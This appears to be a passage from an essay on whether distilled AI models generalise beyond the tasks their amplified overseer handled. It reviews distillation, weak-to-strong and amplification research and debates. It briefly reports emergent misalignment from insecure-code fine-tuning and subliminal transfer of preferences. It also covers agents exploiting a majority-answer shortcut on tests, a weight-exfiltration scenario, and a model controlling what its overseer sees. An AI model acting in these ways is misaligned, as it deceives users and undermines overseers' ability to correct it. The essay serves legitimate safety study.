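Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first tested this method on a small model whose full training history they knew. They pretrained it on maths problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained one copy on problems of 11 to 14 operations by reinforcement learning, and used it as the teacher for another copy. On problems of 11 to 14 operations, the student acquired 93 to 96 percent of the teacher's improvement. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither copy had practised, the student acquired a smaller share of the improvement,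 but still most of it (76 to 86 percent).

The results with ordinary language models were less encouraging. Qwen3-8B learned from the larger Qwen3-32B, using one of three sets of maths problems at a time. On the tests that Wang and colleagues class as in-distribution, it reached 99 percent of its teacher's score. On harder competition problems, which its training did not cover, its score fell by about 3 points, although the teacher generally did better on these than the student had before training.

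When Wang and colleagues trained the student on a mixture of 90 percent easy problems and 10 percent problems from a broader collection, it beat the base model on all five tests. This suggests that adding a little variety to the training problems can help a lot. But on AIME, the hardest competition, they counted a problem as solved if any of eight tries succeeded, whereas the earlier loss was in the average over eight tries. The broader problems may also have been more similar to the competition problems, in which case the gain would be due more to coverage than to transfer.

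Skills learned separately did not combine automatically. One student model learned coding and how to handle long documents from different sets of examples, and improved on tests of each. But on coding questions about long documents, it scored 44 percent, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50 and 58 percent. Real questions often require combining skills that a model may have practised only separately. For example, someone planning a bus network has to consider budgets and geography together.

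### Shared methods and shared topics

If practice carries over only through shared elements, as Thorndike and Woodworth thought, then how far it carries over depends on what counts as an element. A maths problem has a topic, such as probability, and a method of solution. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*.

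They used 2,000 problems from two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). Half the problems in each topic called for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes. The other half called for double counting, or counting one thing in two ways. For example, if each of n guests at a party shakes hands with the other n − 1, adding up every guest's handshakes gives n(n − 1). Each handshake involves two guests, so the actual number of handshakes is half that total.

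Goudarzi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 450 worked solutions of one kind and tested them on another. For a test on probability problems solved by double counting, they trained one model on combinatorics problems solved by double counting and another on probability problems solved with invariants. Each of the four kinds of problem served as the test once, so each training set matched the test once in method and once in topic. An unusually good training set therefore could not by itself explain the average result.

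Practice with the same method led to higher scores than practice on the same topic in all 20 comparisons, across five base models, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, with number theory and geometry, the difference was 14.3 points. Problems on the same topic helped less even though they were worded more like the test problems. For one model, practice on the same topic with the wrong method lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points.

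These results support the theory of identical elements, provided that methods count as elements. The researchers chose their elements before training, which avoids the circular reasoning in Thorndike's version. But both methods were probably in the pretraining data of all five models, so the 450 examples may mostly have taught the models when to use a method they already had. Teaching a completely new method could be much harder.

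### Easy practice and weak teachers

Even an amplified overseer will find some questions too hard. Developers may then have to train on easier questions, or on answers that are often wrong, and hope that the model does better than its training.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which judge whether one reply follows an instruction better than another. They fine-tuned one on easy pattern puzzles like those in intelligence tests. It then picked the right answer to much harder puzzles 75 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

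The best-known work on poor answers came from OpenAI at the end of 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on the answers of much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

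The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Like percent transfer, this measure compares indirect training with direct training.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, though by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but over 40 percent when the two models were close in size. When predicting which reply people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. An extra training term that rewarded students for keeping their own confident answers raised the share recovered on language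 tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the most unequal pairs.

Burns and colleagues attribute the student's advantage over its teacher to pretraining. A strong model already has most of the skill, and the weak teacher's answers only have to indicate which task to do. If so, the gains should be largest where the base model is already most capable, and smaller on tasks that neither model can do. The experiments mostly varied the quality of the answers and kept the questions similar, so a student that beat its teacher in them might not do so on unfamiliar questions.

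Anthropic later gave this research problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better training methods over five days. The student had to learn which of two chat replies was better, and was tested on comparisons from other collections as well as the one it had trained on. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two human researchers had tuned in a week.

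The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so scores on even the unfamiliar data guided their search. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new subjects. Both worked for maths, but one failed on code, where the student's own first guesses were much weaker. When they applied one of the top methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

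They also found that an out-of-distribution test can miss a shortcut. In maths, for example, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. Tricks like this also worked on the harder test problems, because both sets had the same pattern. A model can therefore pass such a test without having learned to check a solution.

### Conduct can spread further than skill

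Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour as well as its abilities, and the changes in behaviour sometimes spread well beyond the training task. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. The effect did not appear in a control experiment where the code was just as unsafe but the user had asked for it to teach a security class. The harmful answers therefore seem to have come from the model learning a willingness to harm users, rather than from the unsafe code itself.

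In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The preference generally transferred only if the student and teacher came from the same base model, as they usually do in amplification.

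A disposition may spread further than a skill because the model has less to learn. A pretrained model can already write as a helpful assistant or as a villain, so fine-tuning only has to make one of them more likely, and the change then shows up on every subject. Solving a new kind of equation, by contrast, requires a method that works for that equation. The results of Clymer and colleagues fit this explanation. Their tests suggested that fine-tuned reward models had largely learned to favour replies that read like ordinary internet text. One model trained on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84 percent accuracy, but such models often failed when an instruction offered the model $100 for answering incorrectly.

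No experiment has measured the spread of skills and habits on one scale, though, and the distinction between them isn't sharp. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small network to match a digit-reading network's outputs on images of pure noise, using only outputs that did not stand for digits. It learned to read more than half of real handwritten digits, provided that both networks had started from the same weights, so skill can spread this way too. Still, the more likely problem for a distilled model is that it will apply an overseer's habits, such as telling people what they want to hear, to questions it can't answer as accurately as the overseer.

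### Missing skill, failed transfer and inconsistency

A wrong answer to an unfamiliar question can have several causes. Fine-tuning may have failed to transfer, or the model may never have had the necessary skill. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to separate the two:

elicitation = score after training on other tasks ÷ score after training on the task itself

Suppose a model fine-tuned on English instructions scores 60 percent on Spanish ones. If the same base model scores only 63 percent after fine-tuning on Spanish, elicitation is 95 percent (60/63), and the main problem is that the model knows little Spanish. If it scores 90 percent, elicitation is 67 percent (60/90), and the model fine-tuned on English left much of its Spanish ability unused. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning on Spanish may also teach the model something new. Clymer and colleagues tried to limit this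 by using at most 650 examples.

A model may also have a skill but use it only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Given several chances, the same models could solve every family, so they had the skill but did not apply it reliably.

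Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89 percent of the time. The questions were also based on ones that some model had already failed, and pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a transit adviser that works with text might be more consistent. Still, anyone who asks one question in each new area will overestimate how dependable a model is there.

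The hardest problem is establishing that a task is out-of-distribution at all. In chess, researchers could delete every board with three queens before training. With language models, few people outside the company know what the pretraining data contain, and even the company may find it hard to tell whether a kind of problem is almost absent from trillions of words. Researchers therefore usually call a task out-of-distribution if it was missing from the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels ignore pretraining. They classed a maths test as in-distribution only if three models trained by reinforcement learning all kept more than 97 percent of the base model's score on it, so those models' poor results on the other tests are unsurprising. Their result with Qwen3-32B as the teacher is more informative, because its scores were not used to classify the tests.

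Researchers who don't know what a model saw in pretraining can misjudge what it learned from later training. A model may seem to transfer a skill that it had already practised on thousands of web pages. It may also seem to lack a skill because the base model doesn't follow the test's format, and a few hundred examples of almost anything would then appear to teach it. Researchers can rule out memorised answers by writing new questions after pretraining has ended. But the model may have seen many questions of the same kind, and success on the new ones would then be near transfer. The surest method is to pretrain a model on data the researchers control completely, as Wang and colleagues did with their small model, though such a model knows almost nothing else.

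## Is a distilled model limited to the tasks its overseer handled?

The evidence on practised people suggests an argument about distilled models:

1. A distilled model practises only on questions that an amplified overseer has answered.
2. This practice teaches it links between particular kinds of question and particular kinds of answer, and not the overseer's method of working answers out.
3. A new kind of task shares few of those links.
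4. The model's quick answers to the new task will therefore often be wrong, even where the overseer could have worked out the right ones.

If all four steps hold, the fast model is useful only for tasks similar to those it practiced. A transit office would have to go back to the slow overseer whenever a city was unusual, which is when the office most needs help. Each step is partly true, but none holds for every model and every task.

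### Where the argument is too strong

The first step is true of the chess networks, but it leaves out a language model's pretraining. Ai2's *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* found that a model trained on third-grade questions scored almost as well on college-level science and maths questions as it did when trained on college ones. The third-grade questions can't have taught it college science, so it must have learned that in pretraining.

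Pretraining helps less when the overseer works out something that isn't in any existing text. Amplification is meant to produce such answers, so the first step is closest to true for the method's more ambitious uses.

The model also practices on more than the questions users ask. For example, an overseer deciding whether a city should build a tram line asks about ridership, construction costs and road space, and the model can train on all of these sub-questions. Many of them also come up in quite different problems.

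However, an amplified overseer may have a narrower range than the person inside it. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, has considered showing people only a small piece of a question at a time, because a long message could contain something designed to mislead them. He acknowledges that this replaces the person with a poorer overseer, who can respond only to the billion or so most common short queries. Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI safety, objected that people working this way can't use much of what they know. For example, a translator draws on knowledge that she can't put into words and that comes to mind only when she sees a whole sentence in context, so she can't use it if she sees two words at a time. Dai thinks the same is true of understanding what a user really wants.

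This is a serious objection, and it fits the research on expertise, since a chess master shown four squares at a time could not use a ten-piece template. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and Dai received half of it for this line of criticism. Christiano's partial answer is that the overseer can learn to consult outside sources, such as reference books and human experts, to make up for what it has lost.

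The second step, that practice teaches specific links, is sometimes right. The models that learned to give a clock's final position directly did worse on unusual sequences than models that wrote out every step. But the chess network that imitated Stockfish applied the rules of movement almost perfectly on boards unlike any in its training, so it had learned something more general than a list of positions.

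Developers can't tell from a distilled model's accuracy on the kinds of question it practised whether it has learned a method or a large collection of special cases. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that good statistical generalization doesn't explain everything people value in language models, because the data do not determine a unique model. Two distilled models, one that learned a method and one that learned special cases, could match the overseer equally well on every practised kind of question and differ only on a new kind of task.

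The number of links a new task shares with the old ones depends on how large the links are, as it did with the text editors. A question about a new city may match no earlier question as a whole but still consist almost entirely of familiar parts.

The last step counts all failures as the same, but a model can be mediocre without being useless or dangerous. One commenter on *Prize for probable problems* objected that a model's good conduct matters most in extreme situations, which developers can't easily test. Christiano replied that the model's performance would of course fall back towards the average in unusual situations, because its learned heuristics suit the situations it was trained on. He was mainly concerned with whether it would stay corrigible, meaning that it would keep helping people and leave them able to correct it.

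So Christiano accepts much of the argument about skill but doubts that it applies equally to conduct. The fine-tuning experiments give him some support, since habits sometimes spread much further than skills, but harmful habits spread too. He also conceded, in a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or found a way of training that would ensure it.

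### Building a new answer from familiar parts

If a new task splits into sub-questions that the model has practised, Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts a lot of transfer, because those sub-questions are the identical elements. This is the best reply to the argument, even though the theory seems to support it.

Suppose an overseer has worked only on inland cities, and someone asks for a transit plan for a city on two islands. The overseer can split the problem into smaller questions: how many people live near each landing, how long a crossing takes, how many buses can meet each boat, and what the service costs per year. A ferry that can carry one load at a time is much like a train on a single track, so even the questions about boats may be fairly familiar to the overseer.

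This reply is convincing, but it applies more to the amplified overseer than to the distilled model. The model now answers the parts, while someone else splits the question and combines the answers. To answer the question about the islands in one step, the model would have to combine the parts internally, and training on final answers doesn't guarantee that it can. The student model described earlier, which learned coding and long documents separately, got no better at coding questions about long documents.

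Choosing how to split a task may also be an unpractised skill. Someone used to inland cities might plan the buses on each island but never check whether the last ferry leaves before the evening shift ends. The plan could then strand the hospital's nurses even though every sub-answer was right. Research on people gives reason to expect such mistakes. Programmers who solved a problem in a second language tended to keep the method that suited the first language, and chess experts who knew a familiar way to win stopped looking for a shorter one.

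A person who does the splitting can at least stop and think about what is different. But people are slow and expensive, so developers will want a model to learn this job too. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained one model to split questions by imitating thousands of demonstrations, then used its splits to produce training answers for the fast model. The skill of splitting therefore has its own training distribution, and may be as narrow as any other learned skill.

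Those experiments can't show whether splitting transfers. Each of the five toy problems had a fixed method of splitting that worked for every question. In the shuffle problem, for example, a question about 50 shuffles can be split the same way as one about 12. The sub-questions were also of the same type as the main question, so the models never had to recognise a new type.

A better experiment would hold back two sets of problems during training. The first would combine familiar sub-questions in new ways, but the problems could still be split up by the usual method. The second would use the same sub-questions but require a different method of splitting. If the system did well on the first set and badly on the second, that would suggest it has trouble choosing how to split a problem. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the full amplification loop. The closest results from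 2026 concern distillation alone, and the failed attempts to teach models to solve cryptarithms give some reason to doubt that it works for tasks that require trial and error.

### How errors add up

Reusing familiar parts works only if nearly all the parts are right. In an invented example, an overseer splits a question into 20 sub-questions and gives each one to a copy of the distilled model. The copies correctly answer 99 percent of familiar sub-questions and 90 percent of unfamiliar ones. The errors are independent, nobody checks the answers, and one wrong sub-answer spoils the result.

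| Sub-questions | Calculation | Chance that all 20 are right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 familiar | 0.99²⁰ | 82 |
| 18 familiar, 2 unfamiliar | 0.99¹⁸ × 0.90² | 68 |
| 20 unfamiliar | 0.90²⁰ | 12 |

A model that answers 99 percent of familiar questions and 90 percent of unfamiliar ones correctly would seem to transfer well on an ordinary test, even though its error rate is ten times as high on the unfamiliar questions. The difference is easier to see in a long chain of reasoning. If two of 20 sub-questions are unfamiliar and errors are independent, the chance of answering all 20 correctly falls by 14 percentage points, from about 82 percent to 68 percent.

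The effect grows when the answer to one question is used to answer another. If a question has 20 sub-questions and each takes 20 familiar steps, all 400 steps must be right. At 99 percent accuracy per step, this happens about 2 percent of the time. Amplification therefore can't get far without ways to catch errors, even if every question is familiar.

If three copies answer each unfamiliar sub-question independently and the overseer takes the majority answer, accuracy on each rises from 90 to 97 percent, and the chance of getting all 20 right rises from 12 to 57 percent. But copies of one model have had the same practice and will often make the same mistake. If they always do, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Checking an answer by a different method, such as comparing a ridership forecast with the number of seats on the buses, helps more.

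The example is partly too pessimistic, because many errors don't matter. If one network design costs half as much as another, a 5 percent error in the price of buses won't change the choice. But the example also assumes that the overseer has asked the right questions, which is too optimistic. If the split is sound only 70 percent of the time, independently of the other errors, the 68 percent in the table falls to 47 percent.

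### Each round brings new questions

As the assistants improve during amplification, the overseer can give them harder questions, so even one who always works on the same subject will ask new kinds of sub-questions.

Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* raises this problem about behaviour. Developers may be able to show that the model from one round behaves as well as the previous model did on the previous model's tasks. But they want to use the new model for a wider set of tasks, which includes more important ones and gives the model more ways to act. Good behaviour on the old tasks doesn't establish good behaviour on the new ones. A spam filter, for instance, may be safe only because it can't control who sends or receives messages.

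Much the same is true of skill. In an early round of transit planning, the sub-questions might be how far apart two stations are or what a bus costs. Several rounds later, the person might ask which of two networks would work better if the port closed. That question differs from the earlier ones in kind as well as difficulty, and success on distances and prices is weak evidence that a model can answer it.

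A question with the same wording may need a different answer in a later round. Suppose early questions about how many people use a station were all for estimating revenue, so the right answer was a yearly total. Later, an overseer asks the same question to decide how wide a platform should be, which depends on the busiest ten minutes of the day. A model that sees only the sub-question will probably give the yearly total. Armstrong makes a similar point about a model told to drive someone to a meeting. Whether it may run over a pigeon on the way depends on whether the bird is common or the last of its species, which the instruction doesn't specify. Giving every copy the full context would solve this, but the sub-questions would no longer be small and self-contained.

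The shift can be gradual. In the 2018 experiments, the overseer, the model and the training data changed together, so the model was always learning from questions the current overseer had asked. If each round adds only a few new kinds of sub-question, the model can practise them before they become common. This is a good reason to expect gradual amplification to work better than a few large jumps.

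It doesn't help with the first appearance of each new kind of sub-question, though. Christiano and colleagues could reserve a fixed share of practice for the easiest shuffle questions because they knew from the start which questions the harder ones depended on, but developers can't do this for questions nobody has thought of yet. They can at least read what the overseer asks, which a commenter on Armstrong's critique considers one of the main attractions of amplification. A new kind of sub-question may be visible in the record, whereas a similar change inside a network would be very hard to spot.

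### Go, calculus and molecules

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of amplification, and Christiano answered many of its points. Part of the dispute was about what distillation loses.

Yudkowsky accepted that the loop works in AlphaGo, even though the network learns only part of what a search finds. When the program searches again with the trained network, it plays better than it did with the original short search, but worse than if it had actually searched that much longer. This loss is tolerable because the rules of Go determine who won, so training can always correct the network against an outside standard.

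He contrasted this with an imaginary Go network that finds slightly better moves the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, run the first network onwards from there, and repeat. If the original network would eventually stop improving, the faster version will too. The loop gets no outside feedback on whether its play is getting better or worse.

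Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person has only a short time. This is plausible for a transit plan. Whether it is true in general depends on whether thinking can be divided into short pieces without losing something essential.

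A comment on *Prize for probable problems* points out another advantage of board games. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, the judge is a fixed calculation that evaluates the whole board without advice from the network, whereas a human overseer depends on the model for advice, and the model may control what the overseer sees. The comment suggests giving AlphaZero's judge the same weaknesses and testing whether training becomes unstable. The experiment would be worth doing because success at Go is otherwise weak evidence about overseers who rely on their own assistants.

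Yudkowsky's hardest example was a long succession of people who each work for one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He doubted that they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus, because he thought no everyday metaphor conveys the idea well enough for engineering. If the workers succeeded by following rules that none of them understood, the system would have an understanding that its members lacked, and their good intentions might not control what it did.

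This challenges the reply that new tasks split into familiar parts. Some tasks may not split that way, or may do so only in a way that someone who already understands the answer could find. Christiano thought the disagreement depended on how far people can break up cognitive work. He wanted to find simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky would predict different results, then test them. That was a sensible response, but it left the question open.

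Dai gave an example in which splitting a task into sub-questions makes it harder to learn. A network may be able to learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from measurements. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would instead ask for a simulation of the molecule, which is probably much harder to learn than the one property. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would have to invent it first. This is a problem for amplification, which is practical only if learning to answer all the sub-questions is not much harder than learning the original task.

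Christiano replied that the overseer doesn't need to simulate the molecule. The process only has to find some structure that lets the model make good predictions, and sometimes this will be a rule of thumb that works even though nobody understands why. Developers would then need a separate argument that using it was safe. Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't just train an ordinary model on the measurements and use it as a tool. Christiano thought the method might end up looking like that, though he expected to find a more natural way to combine the two.

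Under this reply, the method can still be fast, but narrow transfer is more likely. A simulation based on the laws of physics should work for a new class of molecules if the calculation is accurate enough, but a rule of thumb learned from measurements may work only for molecules like those in the data, and reading the rule wouldn't show where it stops working.

Yudkowsky also asked how good an imitation has to be. A model that behaved exactly like a trustworthy, slightly less intelligent person would be fairly safe, but one that people merely couldn't tell apart from that person might have any flaw that people can't detect. Christiano didn't rely on perfect imitation. He expected imperfect models to make widespread mistakes, and wanted to design the system so that less capable models weren't more dangerous. Narrow transfer makes this harder because a model may match its overseer closely on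 practised questions but poorly on others. Tests on the practised questions would then overstate the overall match.

### Training on the questions people now ask

The most direct remedy is to have the overseer answer some of the new questions and train the model on the answers. Christiano developed this idea in a proposal called learning the prior, which *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains in simplified form. The proposal aims to let people decide how lessons from old cases apply to new ones, instead of leaving this to whatever a network has learned.

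Suppose developers have ridership records for hundreds of bus lines in inland cities and want forecasts for many possible lines on the islands. The usual method is to train a network on the inland records and apply it to the islands. The alternative has three steps:

1. The developers search for a set of background notes, Z, that a person finds plausible and that would have helped her predict the inland records.
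2. She reads the notes and forecasts ridership for a random sample of the island lines.
3. The developers train a network on her forecasts and use it for the rest of the island lines.

The network never has to go beyond the kind of question it practised, because its practice came from the islands. The person carries the lessons across, with the help of the notes. The best notes are those with the highest value of:

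log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summed over the old records

P(Z) is the probability the person gives to the notes before she sees the records. P(y | x, Z) is the probability she would give to the recorded ridership y on line x if she took the notes as true. For example, she might think one set of notes is 10 percent likely to be true, but give the records a probability of only 1 in 1,000 if she assumed those notes. She might think another set is only 1 percent likely to be true, but give the records a probability of 1 in 20 if she assumed that set. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 10,000 for the first set and 5 in 10,000 for the second, so the developers would choose the second.

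A few pages of notes can't hold everything a large network can learn from billions of records, so Christiano suggested that the notes could be as long as a library, with a model to store them and an amplified overseer to consult them. One reader asked whether this brought back the original problem, since the overseer's assistants are networks that were trained on the old records to use the notes. Christiano answered that developers should train one model on both sets of questions, or a separate model for each, and never train a model on one set and then run it on the other.

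That answer avoids the need for far transfer, but much of the original argument still holds. The distilled model is limited to the kinds of task its overseer handled, and the remedy is to have the overseer handle more kinds. That may be hard to do. Christiano has said that notes good enough to compete with an ordinary network might have to look much like the network's own weights, which people can't read. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

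It also requires a random sample of the new questions. Developers can draw one if they already have a list of the bus lines they want to assess, but they can't sample questions that people will ask next year.

Even a perfect sample lets developers estimate only average quality, not the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 overseen answers and then answers 100,000 more questions of the same kind, and each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous. There is about a 90 percent chance that the first 10,000 answers include no disasters, but a 63 percent chance that the next 100,000 include at least one. When a reader of the proposal raised this problem, Christiano agreed that the method limits only average errors and that developers would need something else for failures too rare to appear in training.

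Developers can keep checking answers after they release the model. If the overseer slowly works out the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no mistakes in the model's answers, developers can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. This works even if the questions have changed since training, because the sample comes from the questions people are asking now. But 300 checks will usually miss a new kind of question that makes up only one in a thousand, so the average can hide the model's mistakes on it.

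If the checks find mistakes, the developers can retrain. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this kind of engineering depends on being able to understand problems and design fixes, and breaks down when a large change in conditions is coming. The criticism is fair for a single large change, such as giving a model much more power than it had in any test. It is weaker for a transit adviser that handles a few unusual cities each year, because the developers have a chance to fix problems after each city and before the next.

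### Returning to slow reasoning

A distilled model could also send unfamiliar questions back to the amplified overseer. This resembles Logan's account of practised people, who recall an answer if they have one and otherwise work it out. Sending back only unfamiliar questions would keep most of the speed gained from distillation, because the model would still answer ordinary questions at once.

Unfamiliar questions are hard to recognise. A detector has to learn to recognise them from examples, and developers lack examples of questions nobody expected. Confidence is a poor guide, because KataGo rated its win as nearly certain while it was falling for the ring attack, and the chess experts were just as sure of the smothered mate. Developers could train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but models that learned from the same overseer may all make the same mistake.

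Slow reasoning also takes a lot of work. If each question splits into 20 sub-questions at each of three levels, the overseer needs 8,420 sub-answers. Suppose instead that a slow answer takes only 100 times as much work as a quick one, that one question in 100 is new, and that the detector flags 90 percent of new questions and 5 percent of familiar ones. About six questions in 100 then go to the overseer, five of them unnecessarily. The average question takes about seven times as much work as it would with quick answers alone, and one new question in ten still gets a quick answer.

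A developer could catch more of the new questions by setting the detector to flag more, but the system would run more slowly. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach, because less careful developers would have a faster product. He was discussing methods for the most powerful AI systems, where competition may be fierce. A city that makes one large transit decision every few years could easily wait for the slower answer.

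Returning to the overseer doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the overseer's assistants are copies of the same model. If two of 20 sub-questions are unfamiliar, the slow answer has a 68 percent chance of being right, as calculated above. That may still be much better than the quick answer, and a person who sees the sub-answers may notice an odd one. But if the model has never encountered anything like the new task or its parts, slow reasoning will compound its errors.

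### More varied practice

Developers could also try to make training more varied, so that fewer tasks are unfamiliar to the model. Some of the evidence for this is good, since variety in training helped both the ChessBench network and a language model learning maths.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* applies the same idea to how a model behaves. It suggests using a program to generate many scenarios around important decisions. In one, a user argues persuasively that the model should smuggle its weights out of the developer's control to prevent a disaster. A model that has practised refusing in hundreds of such situations is more likely to refuse in the next one, especially if the examples vary in ways that matter.

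Developers still have to guess which kinds of variation matter. KataGo's extra practice with rings, for example, varied them in too few ways. A program that generates a million scenarios may vary the names, places and arguments but give them all the same underlying structure, and the model could learn to recognise that structure. Its score on newly generated scenarios would then be excellent but a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

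If an overseer can answer only 10,000 questions, developers can spread them across a hundred kinds of city or use them all on one. Focusing on one kind will produce better answers for that kind of city, but worse ones when something changes. Covering many kinds seems better if developers don't know what users will ask, but it reduces the advantage of having a specialised model.

Varied practice may be most useful for the skill of splitting questions into subquestions. If every training problem splits in the same way, training doesn't reward a model for recognizing when that split is wrong. Problems that look alike but need different splits would require the model to examine each problem before splitting it. The studies of people who practised calculations in mixed order offer some support for this approach, though nobody has shown that it works for an amplified overseer.

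### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The remedies are much more promising when people can tolerate some mistakes. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average performance over a long time. In such a situation, the model may do badly for a while after the questions change, but developers collect new data and retrain it before the damage adds up.

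He states the goal as a bound on the total loss compared with an ideal model:

total loss ≤ a constant × ρ × k × √T

T is the number of decisions. ρ is the largest difference any one decision can make, assuming the model behaves ideally afterwards. k is the delay, the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from a new case. The loss grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the model makes more decisions.

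For example, suppose the constant is 1, each decision causes a loss of at most one unit, and retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up. After 10,000 decisions the bound is 10,000 units, which is no better than assuming that every decision went as badly as possible. After a million decisions it is 100,000 units, a tenth of the worst case. Retraining therefore helps most with frequent, small decisions, such as adjusting bus timetables.

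The result also depends on assumptions about training. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for the standard training method when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss function of a neural network isn't convex, and Christiano offers only an informal argument that neural networks should adapt in a similar way. He also assumes a good measure of how well each decision turned out. For transit, that measure may not be available for years, and by then the model will have made many more decisions.

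If one decision can destroy most of what people care about, ρ is enormous and the bound is not reassuring. Retraining can't undo such a decision, and random checks will probably come too late to prevent it. Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate problem. He also warns that small decisions can be dangerous if people don't understand them, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of steps that each look harmless.

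A transit authority can identify some irreversible decisions in advance, such as selling the land under a disused railway, and require slow reasoning and human approval for them however confident the model is. Other decisions are irreversible for reasons nobody has noticed. A cut to an evening bus service may look easy to reverse until the only nearby clinic closes because its staff can't get home. Deciding which questions need slow reasoning itself requires judgment about unfamiliar cases, and a fast model may judge those badly too.
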